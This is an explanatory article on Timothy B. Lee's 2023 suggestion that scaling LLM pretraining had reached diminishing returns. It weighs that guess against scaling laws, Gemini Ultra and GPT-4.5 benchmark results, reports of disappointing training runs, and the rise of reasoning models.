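# Timothy B. Lee on whether scaling up pretraining has hit diminishing returns

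## Scaling laws and Lee's guess in December 2023

Timothy B. Lee is a technology journalist who writes Understanding AI, a newsletter about how artificial intelligence works and how it affects the economy. In December 2023 he suggested in the newsletter that training ever larger language models on ever more text, the method behind the leading chatbots, had begun to yield smaller gains. He labelled this a guess, and returned to it several times over the next two years as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released their next models or held them back.

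Lee started the newsletter in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *About Timothy B. Lee*, he says he previously worked for the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica and has a master's degree in computer science from Princeton. He also recalls that ChatGPT surprised him more than self-driving cars or voice assistants had, so he did not start out as a sceptic. Most of the posts discussed here are partly paywalled, so this account of them relies on their public text and Lee's later summaries.

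### Pretraining and scaling laws

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Almost all current models use a neural network design called the transformer. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of their training. Lee and Sean Trott, of the University of California, San Diego, described it in July 2023 in *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*. The model receives a piece of ordinary text, such as "I like my coffee with cream and", and predicts the next word. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network (175 billion of them in the largest version of GPT-3), start out essentially random. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts them slightly to make the right word more probable, and the process repeats over hundreds of billions of words. The method could be scaled up so far largely because nobody has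 to label the text by hand.

Researchers track the result with a single number, the prediction error or "loss". They show the model text it has not seen, record the probability it assigned to each token that came next, and take minus the natural logarithm of that probability. This gives 0 for a token assigned a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens.

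Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this error falls as training grows. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained transformers of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The errors fell along smooth curves. For compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, the fit was

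L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant of about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. (One petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.) The formula assumes that the developer picks the best model size for the budget and has enough data.

The exponent is very small. Ten to the power −0.05 is 0.89, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. With the constant included, one petaflop-day gives a loss of 2.66, ten give 2.37 and a hundred give 2.11. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that a developer has to double the compute twenty times to halve the error, which is a factor of about a million.

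How bad this looks depends on whether the gains are measured in loss or in probability. A loss of 2.66 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 7.0%. At 2.37 the figure is 9.4%, and at 2.11 it is 12.1%. The second tenfold step therefore reduces loss by less than the first but raises the probability by slightly more. It also takes ten times as many operations, so the gain per operation shrinks by either measure.

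Language is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make some error and the curve must eventually flatten, as Kaplan and colleagues expected. They estimated that their formulas would break down at or before roughly 10⁴ petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor to the law, so that only the error above the floor shrinks with compute, and treats the law as an empirical fit to a limited range. Kaplan and colleagues also advised using most of any increase in compute for a bigger model, but Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in 2022 in favour of far more data. The 2020 exponent is best used as a rough guide to the shape of the curve.

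### What "diminishing returns" can mean

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in their discussion section that power laws bring diminishing returns with scale. In one sense, then, Lee's December 2023 guess had been common knowledge for almost four years. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made this point in November 2024, in a comment on the economics blog Econlib, where Scott Sumner had voiced a suspicion much like Lee's. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," Gwern wrote. Developers knew the rate and used it to plan their models. It would be news if a model did worse than the known curve predicts, a test Gwern also sets out in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*.

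Even a real disappointment could have several causes, and Gwern listed some. Training might have had technical problems. The model might predict text less well than forecast for its compute. It might predict text as well as forecast and still not score better on tests, or score better on tests without users finding it more useful. Or the developer might not have scaled up very much.

Ord separates three things: the scaling law, which relates compute to prediction error; how fast companies increase pretraining compute each year; and the practical value of each tenfold increase. These can change independently. A chip shortage would slow progress even if the law held perfectly. And if a developer has already trained on the best books and articles, a further drop in error may come from predicting forum comments a little better, which few customers would notice.

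A model's usefulness can also improve faster than its error falls. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on real tasks, and warned that smooth improvement might hide qualitative changes. The early GPT models support that warning. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Under the 2020 formula, each step would cut error by only about 19%, but users saw a clear leap each time. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a less encouraging example from programming. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. On the same trend, $1 billion would raise it to about 80%, and $1 trillion to only 90%. The best actual results had already beaten those numbers, though, because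 people had found better ways to use existing models.

### Lee's post on Gemini

GPT-4 was about ten times larger than the model behind the original ChatGPT, Lee later recalled. In 2023, most observers assumed that OpenAI would make a similar leap with GPT-5, and Google looked like the company best able to make one first. Before Gemini's release, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, forecast that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute fivefold by the end of the year.

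Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 in three sizes: Nano, Pro and Ultra. Lee's post, *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*, followed on 18 December. Google's 62-page paper had only four paragraphs on the architecture, which established little more than that Gemini was a transformer. The public could try only the middle model, Pro, which Lee rated as roughly comparable to GPT-3.5. Ultra was not due until the new year, so Lee had to rely on Google's own test scores, in which he saw "only an incremental improvement over GPT-4".

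This surprised him, given Google's resources. He thought Google might have "fumbled the ball in some way", or scaling up conventional language models might have begun to bring diminishing returns. He leaned towards the second explanation, though he added that "at this point it's only a guess". He thought further progress might require significant changes to the standard design, so that models could handle long and complex inputs and reason better about abstract concepts.

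Five months earlier, Lee and Trott had written that the evidence fitted the idea that bigger models are generally better at high-level reasoning. That is compatible with Lee's guess, since bigger models can keep getting better by smaller amounts. But the guess was about usefulness, as far as tests capture it, and Google had disclosed neither Ultra's size nor its training compute, so outsiders had no predicted curve to compare the model with. Lee's wording also links shrinking returns to the need for a new architecture, and the two need not go together. Returns to scale could shrink because good data is running out, for example, and a new architecture would not fix that.

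### Was Gemini Ultra a test of scaling?

The scores come from *Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Google's Gemini Team. All are percentages.

| Test | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), best of several prompting methods | 79.1 | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, five worked examples in the prompt | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), prompting differs | 86.5 | 94.4 | 92.0 |
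| MATH (competition mathematics) | 32.6 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| BIG-Bench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 75.0 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 67.7 | 74.4 | 67.0 |
| Natural2Code (Python, unpublished problems) | 69.6 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 84.7 | 87.8 | 95.3 |

"Incremental" is a fair word for Ultra's improvement over GPT-4, and perhaps a generous one. Google's publicity compared Ultra's 90.0% on MMLU with GPT-4's 86.4% and noted that the prompting techniques differed. For the 90.0%, Ultra wrote out up to 32 separate lines of reasoning and gave the answer most of them agreed on. With the simpler prompt that produced GPT-4's 86.4%, Ultra scored lower than GPT-4. Ultra's clearest lead is on HumanEval, but it nearly disappears on Natural2Code, whose problems Google had kept off the web. HellaSwag is weak evidence either way, because scores on it depend heavily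 on what happened to be in the training data. The Gemini Team found that a hundred extra training steps on relevant web pages raised Ultra's score to 96.0% (with one example in the prompt).

Whether small gains are a bad sign depends on how much more compute Google had used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that training took 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations for Gemini Ultra and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Under the 2020 formula, this 2.4-fold increase should cut the prediction error by about 4%. On a logarithmic scale, it is a fifth of the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some of Gemini Ultra's compute also went to training on images, audio and video. Someone who fully trusted the scaling laws would have forecast roughly the modest improvement that surprised Lee.

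Lee still had some reason to be surprised. Google's model came nine months after OpenAI's, and Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. If Google had benefited from nine months of that progress, its effective advantage would have been nearer 5.4 times, or two fifths of a GPT-sized step, and one might have hoped for a clearer win. But failing to benefit from that progress would fit Lee's other explanation, that Google fumbled.

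The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI rates both as low-precision and derived Gemini's partly from the model's test scores. That makes the argument somewhat circular, because estimating compute from scores assumes that Ultra got the usual performance for its compute, which is what's in dispute. If Google had used far more compute and gained little from it, this method would not have shown it. Epoch AI found that estimates made purely from scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in Gemini's figure would put the true ratio between about 1.1 and 5.2, still far below 70.

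The same table offers a cleaner comparison, between Google's Pro and Ultra. Google trained Pro with a fraction of Ultra's resources, using the same family of methods, and Ultra beat it on every test, by 20 points on MATH. Greater size still made models considerably more useful within one company's family. Nobody had yet built a model that could show whether this would continue beyond GPT-4's scale. The first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

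The next few months did not settle the matter. Google released Ultra on 8 February 2024, and the programmer Simon Willison described it as competitive with GPT-4. A month later Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, counted four new models from four companies that came near GPT-4 or passed it. Their similar performance could reflect a limit to scaling, but it could also reflect similar training budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5, all from early 2024, were trained with between 1.0 and 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, less than its estimate for GPT-4.

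In February 2024, two months after Lee's post, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the four models Willison named. Google said this mid-sized model performed at a broadly similar level to Ultra, as Lee noted in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. If a smaller model could match Ultra so soon, Ultra was not close to the best model Google could have trained with the same compute. This partly supports the idea that Google fumbled Ultra. It also fits Lee's broader hunch that the next gains would come from something other than size.

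When Lee made his remark about long inputs, Gemini 1.0 could take in about 32,000 tokens at once. Kahn (2024), in *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI*, reported that its successor could process more data at once than any rival on the market. The successor was still a transformer, and by the end of 2024 its limit was 2 million tokens. But accepting a long document is easier than using all of it well, and in November 2025 Lee, in *Context rot*, still thought long inputs might slow progress. Abstract reasoning did improve through a significant change, the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024, but the change was in how developers trained and ran the models, which were still transformers. In November 2024, Lee judged that his guess had held up well.

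## How Lee read the reports of disappointing training runs in late 2024

By November 2024, nobody outside the companies had seen a model far beyond GPT-4's scale, so Lee's guess from December 2023 was still hard to check. Then, within five days, three news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were unhappy with the larger models they had been training.

### The reports and the denials

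The Information published the first report on 9 November. It was about Orion, the model that OpenAI intended as GPT-4's successor and released the following February as GPT-4.5. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, quoted the main passages in The Obsolete Newsletter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship model. Employees who had tried it found it better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee thought it was stronger at language tasks, perhaps no better at coding, and possibly more expensive to run.

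Reuters followed on Monday with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which cited three people who described delays and disappointing results at major labs. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters on the record that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Some of the trouble was practical. Hardware breaks down during runs that last for months, and researchers may not know how good a model is until the run ends.

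Bloomberg published the most detailed account on Wednesday, and NDTV reprinted it as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. OpenAI had finished a first round of training Orion in September. The model did poorly on coding questions it had not trained on, partly because OpenAI didn't have enough code to train it on. Three people said the next Gemini was falling short of Google's internal expectations. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its new family, beat the older Opus on evaluations. But one person said the improvement was smaller than it should have been, given the model's size and what it cost to build and run.

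The reports gave no prediction errors, compute figures or test scores, so outsiders could not tell whether the models had done worse than the scaling laws predicted or had only fallen short of people's high hopes. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, that people he had talked to at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then. Orion was also unfinished. OpenAI was still working on its answers and style in post-training, the stage after pretraining, and Bloomberg's source did not expect a release before early 2025.

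The companies' public replies were brief. Google DeepMind said it was "pleased with the progress we're seeing on Gemini", Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall", and an Anthropic spokesperson told Booth that the company had seen no signs of deviations from scaling laws. Anthropic's denial is largely compatible with the Bloomberg story, whose source was weighing evaluation results against cost, because a model can follow the scaling laws and still not improve enough to justify its cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more careful than the spokesperson on a podcast that week, calling the laws "empirical regularities" and saying he would bet on their continuing but was not certain.

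Booth pointed out that both sides had money at stake. A slowdown could frighten investors in the big companies. Sutskever had just founded Safe Superintelligence, which had less funding and fewer chips than its rivals and stood to gain if scale became less important.

### Lee's case in November

Lee responded the same week in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*. He began with the models that had not been released. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. Eighteen months later, by his count (it was nearer twenty), there was no GPT-5, and most observers believed that GPT-4o and o1 were not much larger than GPT-4 and might be smaller. Google and Anthropic had updated their small and mid-sized models but not their largest, Ultra and Opus. Lee took the press reports as further support for his suspicion, wrote that his 2023 guess had "held up well",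 and expected the labs to keep getting disappointing results as they scaled up transformer-based models.

The missing models are good evidence that companies had stopped releasing ever larger ones, but weaker evidence of diminishing returns, because a company may not have built the next size up. Twenty months was also not a long wait. Sevilla noted that GPT-4 had arrived 33 months after GPT-3, with about a hundred times the compute, and another step of that size would need up to a million GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), more than any known cluster had. Lee's argument therefore depends mostly on the reports of disappointment. They support his view on usefulness but are weak evidence against the transformer itself, since the insiders blamed data and cost, and a different architecture trained on the same text would face the same shortage.

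### Small models and the missing Opus

In mid-December, Lee gave a fuller explanation in Understanding AI, noting that small models had been exceeding expectations. Google had already said that its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro roughly matched the older Ultra. Anthropic said its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks, and Google now said that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, beat 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks.

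In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, published that same month, Erdil (2024) estimated that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth of GPT-4's size. The largest models had previously grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Companies no longer published sizes, so Epoch AI inferred them from the speed and price of each model's output. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* lists several causes, including unexpectedly high demand, which pushed companies towards cheaper models, and distillation, in which a large model helps to train a small one.

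A smaller model does not always take less compute to pretrain. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a model a tenth the size trained on ten times as much text needs about the same amount. The smaller model is much cheaper to run, though, and a company with millions of users pays to run it every day.

By then SemiAnalysis had given its own account of the missing Opus. Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws* on 11 December that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it had performed well, "scaling appropriately". They dismissed claims to the contrary as fear, uncertainty and doubt. In their telling, Anthropic kept Opus in-house and improved Sonnet by using Opus to generate synthetic data (training examples produced by a model) and to help with reward modelling, in which a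 model learns to score answers so that training can favour the better ones. The new Sonnet improved a great deal and cost about the same to run.

The general method is well documented. Patel and colleagues explain that to produce programming data, a company has a model write many solutions to a problem, runs them all, and keeps those that pass the tests. When no test exists, another model judges the answers, and a better judge produces a better dataset. The process takes a lot of compute because companies discard much of what the model writes. A big model can be useful for this work even if the company never releases it to customers.

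It is less clear whether Anthropic did this with Opus. In January 2025 Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, contrary to some rumours, 3.5 Sonnet was not trained "in any way that involved a larger or ...". He said Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months earlier, which fits the version released in June 2024, so his denial may not cover the October update that SemiAnalysis was writing about. He also wrote that AI companies sometimes use their extra chips for bigger models that are still unfinished or took more than one attempt, which fits Bloomberg's story better than it fits a model whose training went well.

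### Would a much better model have gone on sale?

Lee respected SemiAnalysis but thought its account came closer to confirming the press reports than refuting them. Everyone seemed to agree that Anthropic had trained Opus 3.5 but not released it. They disagreed only about the reason, and Lee saw a "why-not-both situation" in which Anthropic could have found the model disappointing and also found a use for it.

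Lee concluded that the performance of Orion and Opus 3.5 probably "isn't that amazing", because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sold its big model at a dramatically higher price. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus, $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, or about ten cents, two cents and half a cent for a thousand-word answer. Lee granted that Anthropic had little reason to sell a large model at five times the price of Sonnet if it could transfer most of the large model's abilities to Sonnet. But he argued that a dramatically better model would be worth a dramatically higher price to someone, and OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, which included the most powerful version of o1.

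The inference was premature for Orion. Bloomberg had already reported that OpenAI was still working on it and would probably not release it until the new year, so its absence in December was weak evidence of what customers would pay. Amodei was also still saying that Anthropic planned to release Opus 3.5, although he would not give a date.

Lee's argument has a more general weakness. He establishes that some customers would pay a premium, but a company also needs chips to serve them, and charging a high price won't get it more chips at short notice. Chips running a giant model for a few rich customers can't also run a small model for many others. Altman had complained on Reddit that autumn, in remarks NDTV reported, of "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" about how to use OpenAI's computing power.

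Memory makes the problem worse. A model runs efficiently when all its parameters fit in the memory of a group of closely linked chips. Nvidia's older eight-chip servers hold between 0.6 and 1.4 terabytes, according to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a running commentary on AI hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters needs 1.8 terabytes for its parameters alone. The developer has to either spread it over several servers, which makes it more expensive to run, or build a smaller model. Nvidia's newer 72-chip systems hold 14 to 20 terabytes, but few were available at first. Nesov thinks the largest flagship models of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, probably had several trillion parameters and ran on large systems of Google's and Amazon's own chips. If he is right, very large models returned to the market once the hardware could run them, as one would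 expect if serving costs had been the obstacle.

Chips also limited training. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, nearly fifty times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and answering users. Josh You thought this "would be pretty irresponsible" and did not expect a run of that size until 2027. Reasoning models meanwhile offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the cost.

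The shortage is a good explanation for why no company had built a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4. It is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic built Opus 3.5 but didn't release it. Anthropic was already selling Claude 3 Opus at $75, so unless the new Opus was much larger, the company could have served at least some buyers. Lee's conclusion that Opus 3.5 was probably good, but not good enough to be worth the chips, is therefore reasonable. But this is a judgement about value for money in late 2024, and it would hold even if Opus 3.5 had performed exactly as the scaling laws predicted.

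### "We have but one internet"

Lee took the title of his December post from a talk Sutskever had given a few days earlier, on 13 December, in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Dastin (2024) reported in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* that Sutskever told the audience, "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end." Sutskever said computing power was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet".

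A shortage of text matters because compute and text have to grow together. Under the recipe DeepMind published in 2022, a developer with a hundred times the compute should use a model about ten times as large and about ten times as much text. A developer who cannot find the text has to enlarge only the model or repeat text it has already used, and gets less for the money. The basic scaling law assumes enough data, so a shortage could make a training run disappointing even if the law is correct.

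Lee recalled that in 2023 and early 2024 most people thought there was enough unused data for at least one more generation after GPT-4, and probably two. Sutskever himself, while still at OpenAI, had called the data situation "still quite good". SemiAnalysis dismissed talk of a wall but partly agreed with the new pessimism about data. Patel and colleagues wrote that useful sources such as textbooks were exhausted and that most of the remaining text was of lower quality. They expected companies to compensate with synthetic data, video, and private data, such as Meta's if the company could use it legally. They estimated that Meta's data was about a hundred times the size of the public internet. But researchers and OpenAI employees had told The Information that synthetic data was making Orion resemble the older models.

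On 17 December Lee and his podcast co-host Dean Ball put the question to Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds its models in the open. Ball summed up Sutskever's talk as announcing the end of the pretraining era. Lambert corrected him, saying that only pretraining "as we know it" was ending, in which developers make quick progress by training on more of the internet. He said pretraining would continue with more varied data and training methods, and the line between it and post-training would blur.

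Lambert was also "pretty sure" that prediction error was still falling as compute rose, but he thought most ChatGPT users would no longer notice the difference, a distinction the press reports had missed. His view supports both Lee's guess about usefulness and Anthropic's statement about scaling laws.

Lee asked Lambert why there was no Claude 3.5 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Ultra. Lambert had heard that companies had such big models and mostly used them to improve smaller ones, which he thought was more valuable for now than selling access. SemiAnalysis gave a similar account, but Lambert mentioned having read a SemiAnalysis post about o1, so he may not be a fully independent source. As a small example of the method, his own team had used OpenAI's models to write training answers for its own models.

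Lee did not think the disappointing training runs would stop companies from building data centres. He said post-training had taken one to five per cent of the compute for a model, but might take about 40 per cent with methods like those behind o1. Companies could therefore still want as many chips as they could buy, even if extra pretraining helped less.

### The cost of long inputs

Lee's 2023 guess had also named a specific weakness, the handling of long and complex inputs, and he gave it an article of its own that week, Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*. The difficulty comes from attention, the operation by which a transformer looks back over earlier text for whatever bears on the next token. Each new token requires a comparison with every token before it. The second token needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on, so a text of n tokens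 needs

1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

comparisons. For 1,000 tokens that makes 499,500, and for 2,000 tokens 1,999,000. Twice the text takes four times the comparisons.

GPT-3 repeats each comparison in all 96 attention units of each of its 96 layers, so Lee multiplied the number of comparisons by 9,216. A 10-token prompt then needs 414,720 operations, a 1,000-token prompt 4.6 billion, and a 10,000-token prompt 460 billion. The model also passes every token through its parameters, which takes the same amount of computation per token however long the text is. With GPT-3's dimensions, attention would start to require more computation per token than this somewhere around 75,000 tokens into a text. Lee thought the growth in attention operations was probably why Google charged twice as much per token for Gemini 1.5 Pro once an input passed 128,000 tokens.

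Lee wanted models to handle far more than the 2 million tokens that Gemini could accept. A lawyer might need a summary of hundreds of thousands of emails, and an AI worker that learned on the job would have to retain what it read for years. Engineers had found ways to run attention faster and spread it over many chips, but the computation still grows with the square of the number of tokens. Other designs avoid this, including Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023. Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at every token, so the computation per token stays constant, but it loses details. Researchers at Nvidia, working with Gu and Dao, got their best results from a hybrid with 24 Mamba layers and four attention layers. The Israeli company AI21 built a large model with a similar design and estimated that it needed 9 gigabytes of memory to keep track of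 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 gigabytes for one of Meta's transformers. However, AI21's model scored 80 on the MMLU exam questions, while Meta's scored 86.

Lee was "pretty confident" that scaling up transformers would not be enough on its own to reach billions of tokens. This is a stronger argument for a new architecture than the disappointing training runs were. The number of comparisons between tokens grows in the same way however well pretraining has gone, and a larger transformer needs more computation for each one.

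## GPT-4.5, reasoning models and Lee's assessment in 2025

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It was the first OpenAI model since GPT-4 that clearly came from a much larger pretraining run, so it was a better test of Lee's 2023 guess than Gemini Ultra or the press reports had been.

### A "giant, expensive model"

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's training compute, but outside estimates centre on about ten times GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, those ranges imply between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations, or 6 to 27 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes an OpenAI system architect as saying that no single cluster was big enough, so the company had to spread the run over several.

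Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, or about 20 cents for a thousand-word answer. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but 'Orion's' capabilities already lag competitors*, put the price at 15 to 30 times that of GPT-4o. Sam Altman praised the model's advice and said GPT-4.5 was the first model that felt like talking to a thoughtful person. He also called it giant and expensive, and warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI at first wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but deleted the line within hours.

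OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. All figures are percentages.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 74.4 | 69.1 | – |
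| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixes to real software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test. It also answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. Human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries. But o3-mini, which cost far less to use, was well ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on one of the two programming tests.

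In December Lee had argued that customers would pay dramatically more for a dramatically better model. OpenAI tried charging a much higher price for Orion, which it released as GPT-4.5. It warned on release day that it might not keep such an expensive model available to developers, and a month and a half later it announced that it would withdraw the model. That fits Lee's view that Orion was not good enough to justify the chips it required.

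### The model everyone expected to be called GPT-5

In *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that*, Lee (2025) argued that GPT-4.5 was effectively GPT-5 under another name. He wrote in the subtitle that it "demonstrates the power and limits of pretrained models". Summarising the argument in August, he said that GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4 and that OpenAI had used far more compute on it, but that its performance was so disappointing that the company decided not to call it GPT-5, as everyone had expected it to.

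Two former OpenAI employees similarly told Kahn that the company had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a different explanation in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. He said OpenAI predicts how good a model should be from all the models it has trained before, and that it called this one GPT-4.5 because it matched the improvement expected from an extra order of magnitude.

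Both accounts may be true. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more compute for each new whole-number generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A tenfold increase is half as large on a logarithmic scale, so the 2020 formula predicts only about half as large a cut in prediction error. OpenAI may well have hoped to call the model GPT-5, but the scaling laws did not predict a leap as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

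In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to check whether GPT-4.5 had kept to the trend. tmychow fitted a curve relating compute to test scores for eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so differences in training method should matter less than differences in compute. When tmychow extended the curve to GPT-4.5, the model landed on or above it. But GPT-4.5 came later than the Llama models and from another company, so better post-training could have raised its scores and hidden a shortfall in what pretraining contributed.

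The sceptics judged GPT-4.5's usefulness against its cost and what the industry had promised. In *Hot take*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called it "mostly a nothing burger" and said that pure scaling had reached a wall, or at least massively diminishing returns. He pointed to persistent errors and hallucinations (invented facts) and to the lack of a viable business model. Lee applied the same standard in his March post, which opens by describing scaling laws as the idea that a dramatically larger model will be a "much more capable" one. Kaplan and colleagues had measured only prediction error, and since OpenAI published no such figure for GPT-4.5, outsiders could check only the test scores.

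Some critics went too far. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all six tests, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of machine learning author Andriy Burkov, quoted in Willison (2025), that greater size "no longer provides benefits" unless developers also train a model to reason.

How much GPT-4.5 seems to have gained from its size depends on which model it is compared with. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead*, found it very impressive compared with the original GPT-4 and weak only compared with more recent models. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-4.5 solved 38.0%. But GPT-4o, which most observers thought was no larger than GPT-4, had already reached 30.7%, so better data, post-training and the software around the model must account for most of the rise. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 is therefore a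 better guide to what size added, and it suggests a real gain, but a modest one for the price. That gap would understate the benefit if OpenAI put less work into post-training a model it did not plan to keep.

### How reasoning models work

A reasoning model begins as an ordinary pretrained model. The developer then gives it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums with a known result or programs that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make the successful attempts more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, doesn't require anyone to write out the correct reasoning for the model to copy. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage quoted by Willison, says that models trained this way spontaneously learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until they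 solve it.

Pretraining is partly responsible for the success of reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this clearly in January 2025 with R1-Zero. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it example answers, and the model began to write long chains of thought by itself. The lecture also says that the method seems to have become workable only with models from about 2024 onwards, because weaker ones were not good enough to learn from it. Chen made a similar point about GPT-4.5, saying that a model needs knowledge before it can build reasoning on top.

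These models also use more compute while answering. Noam Brown of OpenAI points out in *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) that a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, so developers could easily afford to let a model think for longer.

A small gain in reliability can make a large difference to long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent of each other. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds with probability

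0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The first model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the second a task of 693. Their scores on a test of single steps would differ by less than one percentage point. Real models can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so the arithmetic is only a guide. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks this compounding of errors is the best available explanation for the sudden improvement in programming agents in late 2025. He says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) that more data and compute had made errors at each step rare enough for people to hand whole projects to the agents.

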